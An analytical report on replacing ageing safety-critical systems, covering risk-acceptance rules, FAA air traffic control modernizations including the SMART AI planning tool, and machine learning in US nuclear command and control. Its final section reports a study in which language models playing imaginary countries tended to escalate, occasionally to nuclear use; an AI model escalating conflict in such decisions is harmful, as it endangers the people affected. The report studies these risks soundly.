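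Suppose a severe failure in the example does $1 billion of harm, and replacement costs $300 million after savings on upkeep. Switching at once prevents an expected 0.007 failures, worth about $7 million. The cost is more than forty times the benefit, so the agency can refuse to switch. Planning a three-year trial and switching if it succeeds prevents an expected 0.25 failures, worth $250 million. The cost is then only slightly above the benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the agency would have to run the trial.

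The French rail rule, known as GAMAB or GAME, requires whoever introduces or modifies a system to prove that it is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces or as comparable systems. According to STRMTG, the French government's technical service for urban rail and similar transport, a 2003 decree imposed the rule on these systems. US regulators apply a similar test to some medical devices, which must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

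STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) applies the French rule to automated road vehicles. The comparison system must have run for at least two years with good results. Designers may offset a weakness in one part with a gain in another, but they may not count the safety gained when travellers give up their cars. If no comparable system exists, they must analyse the risks in detail instead.

When the old system is deteriorating, the result depends on the period compared. In the first year, the hypothetical replacement has an expected 0.26 severe failures, including those from the cutover, against 0.05 for the old system, so it fails the test. Over ten years, it narrowly passes. An agency that uses this rule should therefore choose the period in advance and check that the old system is still good enough to serve as a standard.

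An absolute target puts the burden on whoever wants to run a system, old or new. The old system would miss a target of one severe failure in 1,000 years by a factor of 50, and even a sound replacement would miss it by a factor of ten. Such a target doesn't help a country choose between them, and the country can't simply switch off its air traffic control. A target also needs its own justification. Barrett and colleagues list a figure of 1 in 10,000 that nobody had derived among the doubts in their trial case.

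Under a precautionary rule, the agency chooses the option with the least harmful worst case, and anyone who prefers another option has to show that its worst case can't happen. In the example, a replacement with a hidden fault causes an expected 5.2 severe failures, compared with 0.80 for the old system, so the agency would keep the old system. But 0.80 is the old system's expected total, not its worst case. If its failure rate rose by 30% a year, the total would be 2.1, and the agency could also lose the last person able to repair it. The comparison is fair only if the agency has looked as hard for the old system's worst case as for the replacement's. The rule also ignores probability, so the agency would have to reject the replacement even if the chance of a hidden fault were one in a million.

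The cost test is also hard to apply to extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of ending human civilization, its risk would seem to be infinite. They suggest that the test of reasonable practicability eases this problem, but it can do so only if people put a finite value on the harm, because no cost of preventing an infinite harm would be disproportionate.

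| Rule | Who has to prove what | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | The operator, that a measure it refuses costs grossly more than it is worth | Run the trial and switch if it succeeds |
| At least as safe as before | Whoever makes the change, that safety does not fall | Passes over ten years, fails over one |
| Absolute target of 0.001 a year | Whoever runs either system, that it meets the target | Both fail |
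| Precaution | Whoever prefers the option with the worse worst case, that it can't happen | Keep the old system, if its worst case really is milder |

Because the rules lead to different choices, an official with a favourite option could pick the rule that supports it, so the agency should publish its rule before anyone calculates the totals. It can also combine rules, as the Ministry of Defence does by requiring risks to be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In effect, this sets a ceiling on risk and requires further reductions below it wherever they are worth the money and effort. If a legacy system is already above the ceiling and the country can't do without it, the agency can reduce the load on it, for example by limiting traffic, while it tests a replacement.

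## Replacing air traffic control systems while they run

The FAA can't close the airspace for a month while engineers replace an air traffic control system, so controllers have to keep handling live traffic as it moves from the old system to the new one. The agency has attempted four large modernizations since the early 1980s, with mostly poor results. Some narrower replacements in the same years went well, and comparing them with the large projects is a good way to learn how to switch systems.

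### The Advanced Automation System

In the early 1980s the FAA's en route centres ran on IBM 9020 computers from the 1960s. Between 1985 and 1988 the agency moved the existing software at all twenty centres in the contiguous United States onto newer IBM machines, known as Host. Controllers kept their screens and procedures, and engineers could judge the new machines simply by checking that their output matched that of the old ones.

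At the same time, the FAA was planning a much larger project, the Advanced Automation System (AAS). It was to replace the workstations and software in en route centres, approach control rooms and towers, and to merge many of those facilities. This was the planned system whose key computer was allowed to be down for no more than three seconds a year. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The FAA then kept changing the requirements, partly because controllers and designers couldn't agree on how a screen should replace the paper strips on which controllers note each flight's instructions. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the schedule had slipped by as much as eight years. The FAA cancelled most of the programme that year, after spending about $2.6 billion, of which roughly $1.5 billion produced nothing it could use.

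AAS never reached cutover, except for a minor piece that connected the centres to their radars. The FAA salvaged the new workstations in a smaller project that left the Host software unchanged, and they were working in the en route centres by 2000. Host and the workstations both succeeded, and each changed one layer of the system while keeping the layer next to it as a reference.

### ERAM passes in the laboratory and fails in Salt Lake City

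After AAS, the centres still ran en route software that was partly from the 1960s. En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), which Lockheed Martin built, replaced it. The FAA planned to have ERAM in all twenty centres by the end of 2010.

ERAM passed its tests at the FAA's laboratory in New Jersey. When controllers in Salt Lake City began using it for live traffic in 2009, it sometimes attached one aircraft's identifying data to another aircraft's symbol, and it had trouble handing flights over to neighbouring sectors. Each centre has its own airspace map, local procedures and links to its neighbours, and the laboratory had not reproduced them well enough. Controllers repeatedly went back to Host, which the FAA had kept running at the site. In 2011 the agency added $330 million to the budget and postponed completion to 2014. The last centre switched to ERAM in March 2015, more than four years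 late.

The rollback worked, but it was expensive because each month of delay added another month of paying for two systems, one of which was short of parts.

The FAA had also largely excluded controllers from the design of its new systems. NATCA, the controllers' union, told a Senate committee that the agency was "prohibiting any meaningful level of collaboration". In November 2014 the union's president, Rinaldi (2014), told a House committee that controllers were by then working on nearly every modernization programme. The ERAM programme improved over the same period. It is hard to say how much the controllers contributed, since the programme also got more money and two more years of repairs, but a working controller would notice within minutes an error such as a label on the wrong aircraft.

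Some faults remained in the new system after the cutover. On 30 April 2014, ERAM in Los Angeles received a flight plan for a U-2 spy plane that gave no usable altitude. The software began checking the plane's route against other traffic at every possible altitude, which used so much memory that it interrupted the centre's other flight processing. In August 2015, an upgrade at the Washington centre let controllers save customized windows, but the software failed to clear old settings from memory, which slowly filled until the system broke down. A short trial could easily miss both faults, since the first required a very unusual flight and the second took time to develop.

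### NextGen and the aircraft that were not ready

ERAM was part of the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen), a program begun in 2003 to move air traffic control from radar to satellite navigation. Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025) reports that NextGen cost $15 billion and had delivered about 16% of its expected benefits by the end of 2024. Airlines complained that the average flight between US airports had become longer between 2010 and 2018, a period for which the FAA credited NextGen with billions of dollars in benefits.

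GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* attributes many of the milestones missed after 2018 to COVID-19. Weak management also contributed. GAO found that the FAA had not updated its lifecycle cost estimate since 2017 and had no plan that ranked the programme's risks and set out how to address them.

An air traffic agency can finish its own part of a cutover and gain very little until aircraft operators and others finish theirs. NextGen's new position reports come from a transmitter on board each aircraft. The FAA finished its network of ground receivers years before January 2020, when it first required most aircraft in busy airspace to carry the transmitter. Until then, controllers had to handle equipped and unequipped aircraft together, and a new procedure saves little time if half the aircraft in the queue can't fly it. The FAA also had to keep its radars.

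### The Brand New Air Traffic Control System

In May 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a fourth attempt, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress gave it $12.5 billion that July. Its first phase replaces communications, surveillance, weather and training equipment by December 2028. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (September 2026) calls the speed unprecedented. Voice radios, for instance, would arrive nine years earlier than the FAA had planned.

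The FAA has made progress on the simplest part of the work, replacing copper lines with fibre. It had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 lines by May 2026, and Bedford put the count at 3,700 on 1 December. If the two figures are comparable, the FAA converted about 190 lines a month in between and, at that rate, would finish around August 2027, more than a year before its deadline. But the network failed in November while one of those conversions was under way in Arkansas, so the number of lines replaced is a poor measure of how well the work is going.

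GAO was much more critical of the planning. The FAA had 11,389 project schedules for the first phase but no master schedule. Different teams were due to install equipment at the same sites, and generally no one had coordinated the dates to limit disruption for controllers.

If 1,000 sites each had two four-week installations scheduled at random over two and a half years, the two would overlap at about 62 sites. When one team is working on a site's main line and the other on its backup, the site may briefly have neither, and nobody could see this from either team's schedule alone.

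The president of Peraton, the company in charge of integrating the programme, told the Washington Examiner that it has software for the problem, which uses AI to analyse millions of data points on construction, equipment, staffing and risk (*Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist*). Planners can check any date the software proposes, but it can find a conflict only if somebody has recorded which jobs depend on which. The FAA would normally record that in a master schedule.

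The cost is just as unclear. In June 2026, FAA officials gave GAO broad estimates for each part of the first phase but could not produce the analysis behind them. They acknowledged that the estimates left out the government's own costs, most of the first phase's operating costs and everything in the second phase. Duffy had said in April that the whole plan would cost over $31 billion and was mostly on track, according to GovExec (2026). Congress has provided $12.5 billion and the FAA wants about $10.2 billion for the second phase, for a total of about $22.7 billion. The $10.2 billion excludes buildings, which may account for much of the rest, but outsiders can't tell without a lifecycle estimate.

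GAO recommended that the FAA produce a reliable lifecycle estimate and an integrated schedule. The Department of Transportation, replying for the FAA, partially agreed with both recommendations, and GAO stood by them. FAA officials said they planned to deal with the clashing installations but could not say when. In the FAA's defence, it is replacing equipment that could fail while planners work on a schedule. That risk is a good reason to start replacing the copper early, but it does less to justify having no master schedule sixteen months after the announcement.

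The AAS and ERAM experience applies most directly to the second phase, which would replace the software controllers depend on from minute to minute with new automation to track aircraft and optimize traffic. The FAA has set no date for starting or finishing this phase, but its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025) promised a new system by the end of 2028 and a contract that holds the integrator accountable for missed deadlines. Such penalties would have been useful on AAS, but they also give the integrator a reason to continue with a change that is going badly. The contract should therefore treat a justified rollback as work properly done.

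### What SMART does

The FAA has introduced a learned component ahead of the second phase. Its SMART planning system began limited operation around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based system that uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace. The system predicts where traffic will build up, suggests routes and departure times before the flights leave, and revises its forecasts through the day.

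SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including controller staffing. In the process described in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send a proposal to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on it. SMART is not allowed to separate aircraft or give instructions to pilots. It works hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*), while controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute.

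This is a good position for a first learned component. People have time to question a recommendation, and if SMART fails, planners can go back to the methods they used in August. SMART can still do harm indirectly. Suppose a sector can safely take 15 aircraft and SMART predicts 12, so a manager accepts three rerouted flights. If 16 arrive instead of 12, the rerouted flights bring the controller's total to 19. Approval at three levels would give little protection if everyone used the same forecast.

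The FAA awarded the 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, a software company, on 22 June. According to the FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026), it covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, the command centre's new technical backbone, which balances traffic against capacity and supplies the data that SMART uses. The contract combines ordinary modernization with a machine-learning component, as GDIT's contract for US Strategic Command does.

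### The argument over its launch

The FAA's leaders have described SMART differently. Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers stay in charge, while Bedford told Reuters it would be "transformational", as Shepardson (2026) reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. They may be describing different stages of its use, since the FAA first planned to use SMART to reschedule flights after bad weather and intends to move on to coordinating schedules and flight paths before departure. A safety argument for rescheduling flights would not automatically cover this later work.

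Days before the launch, airlines were confused about what they would have to do and still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays a Politico article. The confusion eased when officials described a smaller rollout, according to an excerpt of the same article in *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (LampLighter, 2026). Bedford has also had to deny that SMART is meant to "nationalise" airline schedules, as a headline from CAPA's *FAA Administrator* records. Alaska Airlines has had a better experience with the same vendor's software for its own dispatchers. Alaska's Bret Peyton told OPB for *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that the dispatchers took a while to accept it as "a decision-making aid". One airline's success doesn't show that the approach will work for the whole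 country, because an airline optimizes its own flights, while the FAA has to divide limited airspace among all airlines.

NATCA accepts SMART's purpose. Its president, Nick Daniels, has said that the system is for planning ahead and that humans will separate aircraft. But the union says it had no part in designing or testing the system, which repeats the early mistake with ERAM.

Leeham News, an aviation trade publication, had objected in May that the FAA was buying the system too fast for anyone to verify it. The first live use came 91 days after the contract award. The objection is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the vendor already had a working product and The Air Current's *FAA quietly developing AI-enabled predictive air traffic management system* (2026) had reported work under way in April. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026)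 also quotes a participant as saying that the effort was not focused on "safety critical functions". Still, even a planning tool needs evidence that its forecasts are good, and an airline's experience with the vendor's product does not provide that for the FAA's version.

More than two dozen members of Congress asked for that evidence on 9 October and wanted the FAA to stop using SMART until it answered. Their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) is a fairly good checklist for any agency in this position. They asked who formally decided that SMART was ready for service, whether the FAA completed and signed a safety risk assessment, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked whether staff can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. The letter cites a White House memorandum that classes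 AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which means it requires testing before deployment, independent review and operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the department has put SMART in that category. They had heard that some front-line staff got a few days' notice of the launch or none. Such short notice would leave staff little time to learn when to distrust the tool, and people under pressure tend to rely on automated advice.

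One of the signatories, Representative Don Beyer, had called for a suspension on launch day. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford then eased some of his worries. Evidently, others remained.

The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before extending it. On 10 November, day 50, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres. Its statement did not address the questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). House Democrats were still asking for details two weeks later (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

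### What 180 flights show

The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights over 50 days, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total savings were 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. The rerouted flights averaged three or four a day, at airports that together handle roughly two thousand flights daily.

These savings are plausible, but planners already rerouted flights before SMART existed, and the published figures don't show what would have happened to the same flights without it. The averages also cover only the recommendations that managers accepted, so they don't show how often SMART made bad ones. The 180 flights provide almost no evidence of safety. Even if none of them ran into trouble, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one in 60 rerouted flights.

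The FAA could have run a better trial at almost no cost by taking the flights that SMART identified and managers were content to reroute, then rerouting a random half and leaving the rest alone. With 360 such flights, and a standard deviation of 30 minutes in individual delays, the difference between the two groups' average delays would have a standard error of 30 × √(2/180), or about 3.2 minutes, so a true saving of 10 minutes would stand out. The FAA could still run this trial at the centres that have just begun to use SMART, and could count the aircraft in each affected sector at the same time.

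### Running both systems at once

SMART adds a planning layer to existing systems, so the FAA can simply stop using it. Replacing the software that tracks aircraft is much harder, and an agency should do it in stages:

1. **Run in parallel.** The new system receives the same live data as the old one, but its output goes only to engineers.
2. **Compare.** Software matches the two sets of outputs, and people examine the differences.
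3. **Go live at a few sites.** Controllers use the new system first in quiet hours, then all day, while the old one stays ready.
4. **Roll back when necessary.** The site returns to the old system under rules that the agency wrote in advance.
5. **Retire the old system.** The agency removes it only after every site has worked without it for an agreed time.

Connecting the old and new systems creates a risk. The new system's output must have no way to reach a live screen, or the agency may repeat NORAD's 1979 error, when test data appeared on live warning screens. If the equipment that copies the data feed fails, it must not block the original feed.

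If the new system runs beside the old one for 30 days, and the FAA handles up to 45,000 flights a day, the trial covers up to 1.35 million flights. Engineers may find no disagreement between the systems in which acting on the new one's output would have endangered an aircraft. By the rule of three, they could then conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such disagreements is below 3 in 1.35 million, or about 2.2 per million flights. At 45,000 flights a day, the new system could still produce a hazardous output about every ten days.

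The number of flights cancels out of that calculation, so however busy the airspace is, the agency would need three years without a hazardous output to show that they occur less than once a year. Thirty days is enough to catch the wrong labels that ERAM produced in Salt Lake City, but not a failure like the one caused by the U-2's flight plan. For rarer faults, the agency has to replay recordings of unusual days, test the system with deliberately difficult flight plans and rely on its understanding of the design.

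The comparison also takes far more labour than people expect. If the two systems differ on 1% of flights, engineers have 450 differences to examine every day, which at ten minutes each takes 75 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Many differences will be trivial, such as a predicted time that is two seconds out, and the agency can filter those with limits set beforehand. It should be wary of setting the limits afterwards, when the staff are tired and the deadline is close. If engineers examine only a random tenth of the remaining differences and find nothing hazardous, their bound on the rate of hazardous outputs is ten times weaker, and the system could be producing one every day.

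If the new program is a translation of the old one, agreement between their outputs is weaker evidence that the new one is correct, because both may contain the same mistake. Some of the differences between their outputs will turn out to be errors in the old system that controllers have worked around for years. The agency has to tell controllers which of these errors have been fixed before the switch, because a habit that compensates for an old error may cause a new one.

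### Going live and going back

Starting at one site limits how many failures a fault causes before engineers respond, though it doesn't make faults rarer. Suppose a fault would cause one failure a day if the whole country used the new system, and engineers need three days after the first failure to recognize the fault and switch back. A national launch would lead to about three more failures in that time. At a site with a twentieth of the traffic, the expected number is 0.15. However, the fault would also take an average of 20 days to appear there, instead of one.

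The first site should be quiet, and the second should be as different from it as possible, because success in Salt Lake City is little evidence that a system will work in the crowded airspace around New York. The FAA instead started SMART in the busy airspace around Washington, and lawmakers, mindful of the midair collision there that killed 67 people in January 2025, asked why. There is a reasonable answer for a congestion tool, since quiet airspace has little congestion to predict, but there would be none for software that tracks aircraft.

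The agency can return to the old system safely only if that system has current data. There are about 1,900 new flights nationwide in an average hour, so if the old system had stopped receiving updates an hour earlier, staff would have to enter those flights by hand during an emergency. After going live, the agency therefore has to run the comparison in reverse, feeding the old system everything the new one receives. Controllers also need regular shifts on the old screens, or they will be slow to use them in an emergency.

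Someone must also be willing to give the order to go back. People who have worked on a change for months want it to succeed, and they are often tempted to give it another hour. A written rule removes some of the pressure. It might require going back at once if a label appears on the wrong aircraft, or that night if there are three unexplained restarts in a day, and let the shift supervisor give the order without asking headquarters. The rule should cover small jobs too. The router installation in Arkansas had already failed once, three weeks before the technician forced it through.

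The agency must repeat all these steps for each new version of a learned component. If the vendor releases a new version every month, no version would complete a parallel run of more than 30 days, so the contract should let the agency refuse updates and keep the previous version ready to load.

### Retiring the old system, and a British comparison

During a staged cutover, the old system temporarily becomes easier to maintain, because each converted site frees spare circuit boards for the others. An agency that has converted five of its 20 sites can strip those five for parts. It can then no longer return them to the old system, so it should not strip a site until the new system has run there for at least a full year of weather, holidays and clock changes. The decision to retire the old system also has to rest on engineering evidence, because one year without failures is weak evidence that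 the new system is reliable.

In the 1990s NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, ordered a new en route centre at Swanwick, in southern England, with software that IBM derived from its work on AAS. The FAA then cancelled most of AAS, leaving NATS to finish the derived software. Swanwick was due to open in 1996 but did not open until January 2002, at a cost of about £620 million.

One centre controlled en route traffic over the whole of England and Wales, so NATS couldn't practise on a quieter one. The FAA, with twenty centres, had the easier option of converting them one at a time. NATS trained controllers on the new workstations for months, then moved the operation from the old centre at West Drayton in a single night and limited traffic at first. It kept the older computer that processed flight plans to avoid replacing everything at once. The move went well, after a long delay that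 had given engineers time to fix many faults.

One fault remained in the part of Swanwick's software that checked the number of active workstation roles. It used a limit of 151, when the correct limit was 193. The number stayed below 151 for nearly thirteen years, until NATS added some military positions on 11 December 2014 and brought the total to 153. The next day a controller's workstation entered a rarely used mode and triggered the check. The main server shut down, and so did its backup, which ran the same software. The West Drayton workstations were long gone, so NATS had no older system to return to and had to restrict flights over London while engineers restarted the servers.

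## Deciding function by function in nuclear command

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the two halves of the always/never requirement on NC3 positive control, which ensures that forces can carry out a president's order, and negative control, which ensures that nobody can launch without one. The military sends an order over several radio and satellite links at once to make sure it arrives. To prevent anyone from acting on a false order, crews check each order against codes from sealed packets, two people have to act together, and most US weapons have an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. Hays notes that designers meant these locks to slow the process down.

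Old age mainly threatens the "always" requirement, because a dead transmitter can't deliver an order, though it also can't send a false one. Opacity mainly threatens "never", because a learned component might report an attack for reasons that nobody can work out in ten minutes, and a president might act on it. But each problem can also threaten the other requirement. A broken chip produced false attacks on NORAD's screens in 1980, and a learned filter built to discard false missile tracks could discard a real one. Officials should therefore ask how each component, old or new, could violate each requirement.

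Since 1968, warhead designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. The Pentagon has published no comparable limit on the chance that a false warning leads a president to order a launch.

### "Robust, resilient, and ancient"

General John Hyten, who led US Strategic Command from 2016 to 2019, called NC3 "robust, resilient, and ancient". Cortino and Murphy date its last significant upgrade to the 1980s. They list the main replacements now under way:

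| In service now | Job | Replacement | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B aircraft | Flying command post for the president and senior officials | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |
| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles | E-130J, for the submarine link | Late 2020s |
| SBIRS satellites | Detect the heat of missile launches | Next-Gen OPIR | First launch planned for 2026, polar satellites for 2028 |
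| AEHF satellites | Carry messages that are hard to jam | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development |

The E-4B is based on an early Boeing 747 and is becoming hard to maintain, yet it may have to fly for another decade. The old system also faces weapons its designers didn't plan for. Russia's Avangard glider can manoeuvre in flight, which makes it harder to track than an ordinary missile warhead. Russia and China are also deploying weapons that could disable satellites. Even a perfectly maintained 1980s system might therefore fail to deliver an order against these weapons.

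NC3's age may also protect it. Hays favours modernization but accepts that analogue equipment is less exposed to some kinds of cyber attack. He expects the danger to grow where old equipment connects to new digital parts, so a half-finished modernization could be easier to attack than either the old system or the finished new one.

The argument from isolation is fairly convincing for a closed message network such as SACCS, but it covers only part of NC3. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that most NC3 systems also serve ordinary military operations, and Cortino and Murphy add that the network uses some commercial infrastructure and is moving towards internet-like services. Sharing equipment is also dangerous because, if an enemy attacks a satellite to disrupt a conventional battle, Washington may think the enemy is trying to cut the president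 off from the nuclear forces.

The evidence for replacing worn-out aircraft and satellites is strong, but the need for machine learning depends on what each function requires.

### From the repair shop to the launch order

Automation in NC3 is nearly as old as the missiles. Computers were processing air defence radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s the software for warning satellites could pick out a missile's heat from the background. Saltini and colleagues describe what is automated today. Much of NC3 is secret, so the third column of this table covers only public proposals and projects. The times in the table are rough estimates.

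| Function | Automated now | Machine learning proposed or in use | Time to check an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Reports on the readiness of forces | Predicting failures, searching records | Days or weeks |
| Communications routing | Sending over several links at once | Detecting jamming and intrusions, finding new routes | Seconds, so only a program can do it |
| Sensor processing | Comparing signals with preset thresholds | Telling missiles from other objects | Seconds to a few minutes |
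| Attack assessment | Combining sensor reports, calculating where missiles will land | Merging satellite, radar and intelligence data | A few minutes |
| Planning of options | Calculating flight paths, timing and consequences | Generating and ranking options, simulating an enemy's response | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |
| The decision | Nothing | Advice, and one well-known proposal to automate the response | Minutes, and a missile launch is irreversible |
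| Transmission of orders | Composing and authenticating messages | Detecting suspicious messages | Seconds |

Maintenance is the easiest place to use a learned component. Hays puts predictive maintenance in the lowest of three risk groups, and the Air Force's proposed tool for searching Minuteman III records belongs there too. If a model wrongly predicts that an antenna will last another year, technicians can find the fault at the next inspection, as long as nobody has cancelled that inspection because of the prediction. The main danger is that the model fails to detect the same defect at every site. Commanders can guard against that by inspecting a few sites at random each month, whatever the model predicts.

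Machine learning could help with communications routing because a program can respond to jamming much faster than a person, but orders can become less likely to arrive if the program picks one route instead of using them all. Suppose an attack leaves each of five independent links with a 70% chance of working. An order sent over all five gets through 99.8% of the time. If a learned router sends it only over the link it ranks highest, and that link works 95% of the time, the order fails about twenty times as often. The router should therefore be allowed to add routes but not remove them, a rule that a few lines of conventional code can enforce.

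Hays also worries that automatic rerouting could leave an important official out of a crisis conference, shifting authority to whoever remains on the line. A simple program could prevent this by checking the connections against a fixed list of names. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon's work with AI continues. A machine learning system used for this needs a similar limit, and should never have the power to close the last working link. It might cut off a healthy command post because the post's traffic looked unusual, and traffic will look most unusual during an attack.

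*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes sensor-processing software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other proposals would use AI to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or to find odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. These uses are sensible, but the more tracks a filter removes, the more likely it is to remove a real one. The filter could move doubtful tracks down the operator's list instead of deleting them, while the existing threshold alarms keep running alongside it.

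Attack assessment is harder, because its main safeguard depends on keeping sources of information separate. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Pentagon guidance called for two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight on clouds or an echo from the Moon is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the military, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

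A model that takes data from both sensors can defeat the two-sensor rule. A single fault may cause it to misinterpret both the satellite and radar data, and officers will see two sources that appear to agree. But a combined model might also catch an attack that looks too faint on either sensor alone. The military could get that benefit by using the combined model to direct officers' attention, without counting its output as one of the two confirmations. Each sensor's data would still reach officers by a separate path.

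The risk of using AI in planning depends mostly on when the planning happens. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools that would continuously generate and rank strike options as intelligence changes. In peacetime, staff could spend months checking such a plan for wrong targets or bad assumptions. In a crisis, a president shown three options could not tell that a model had ranked a better one fourth. Hays wants displays that show the trade-offs and leave time to explore diplomacy. A stricter safeguard would require certain options, including waiting, to always appear.

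Only the president can order a launch, and no machine makes that decision today. A commander can recall bombers, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch, so no fallback could correct a learned component's mistake. There is also no simple rule that a monitor could use to recognize a wrong decision.

After a decision, existing software composes the order and crews authenticate it. This function needs machine learning least, because conventional code can compare two codes exactly. A single guess at a code of ten random letters and digits has about one chance in 3.7 million billion of being right. A learned detector of suspicious messages would err far more often, and each error could block a real order or reassure a crew about a false one. The detector might usefully warn technicians about unusual activity on a link, but it should have no power to stop or release an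 order.

### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Attack assessment is also difficult because attacks are so rare. Suppose a learned component makes 1,000 assessments a day and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments. It will produce a false alarm about every 2.7 years. If real attacks come once in 10,000 years and the component never misses one, only about one in 3,700 of its alarms will be real, even though 99.9999% of its assessments are correct.

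Nobody knows how often real attacks would come, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed rate. With one attack a century, about one alarm in 38 would be real.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent. If it wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the component's false alarms, a confirmed false alarm will occur about once in 2,700 years. But if it wrongly confirms a tenth of them, perhaps because one model processes the data from both sensors, a confirmed false alarm will occur about every 27 years.

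The same alarm also means more during a crisis. If officials have good reason to think there is a one in 1,000 chance of an attack this week, a real attack is much more likely than usual, while the chance of a false alarm in the week is still 0.7%. This table gives the chance that an alarm is real, assuming that both sensors always detect a real attack:

| Alarm | Ordinary times | Week with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack |
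|---|---|---|
| From the learned component alone | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 8 |
| Confirmed by an independent sensor | About 1 in 5 | 99% |
| Confirmed, but a tenth of false alarms fool both | 1 in 370 | 59% |

In the crisis week, the shared weakness lowers the probability that a warning is real from near certainty to 59%, so a president who launched on that warning would have a 41% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The true risk could be higher, because crises also bring more events that cause false alarms, such as exercises, jamming and unusual force movements.

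Warning systems should not show officers only a confidence score, as the Thule radar did when it reported a 99.9% certainty of attack. Officers also need to know how often such alarms have been wrong and whether the confirming evidence came from a separate source.

Even a rate of one false alarm per million assessments would be hard to establish. By the rule of three, engineers would need three million assessments without a false alarm, which would mean running one unchanged version of the model continuously for just over eight years. They could test it faster on recorded data, but the result would cover only the kinds of events in the recordings.

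### Training for an attack that has never happened

The military has plenty of data on missile launches. Countries test missiles and launch satellites every year, and Iran fired roughly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in October 2024. Engineers can use data from these launches to train a component to recognize a rocket's heat or calculate its path.

No country has data on a large nuclear attack against the United States. Such an attack might include decoys, jamming, attacks on satellites and missiles fired from submarines close to shore. Engineers have to simulate these attacks, so a model that detects 99% of the simulations has learned to recognize the attacks its designers imagined. An enemy would try to plan a different attack and might try to corrupt the training data.

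The case for machine learning is much stronger in sensor processing than in attack assessment, because engineers can test whether a component recognizes a rocket but can't test in the same way whether it recognizes the start of a nuclear war. Agahi also argues that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

Predicting an attack before any launch would be harder still. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns about AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles on the ground through hacking, sabotage or air strikes. It argues that confident predictions could encourage pre-emptive attacks on another country's nuclear forces. This concern is sound, because radar cannot confirm a prediction before a missile is in the air, and if the United States strikes first, it may never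 learn whether the prediction was right. The article's evidence that such tools are entering nuclear command comes from contracts and officials' statements, so it is hard to judge how far the work has gone.

### Language models in crisis games

Language models could also help officials think through a crisis. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, nuclear policy analyst Robert Peters (2026) argues that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but that responsible governments cannot give a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. An escalation pathway is a sequence of moves and countermoves by which a limited conflict grows. Staff already explore these sequences in war games, but a game with senior officials takes months to arrange, while a model could run thousands overnight.

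Whether those thousands of games would be informative depends on how the models play. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a model act as eight imaginary countries, which chose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the developer's training choices seem to matter a lot.

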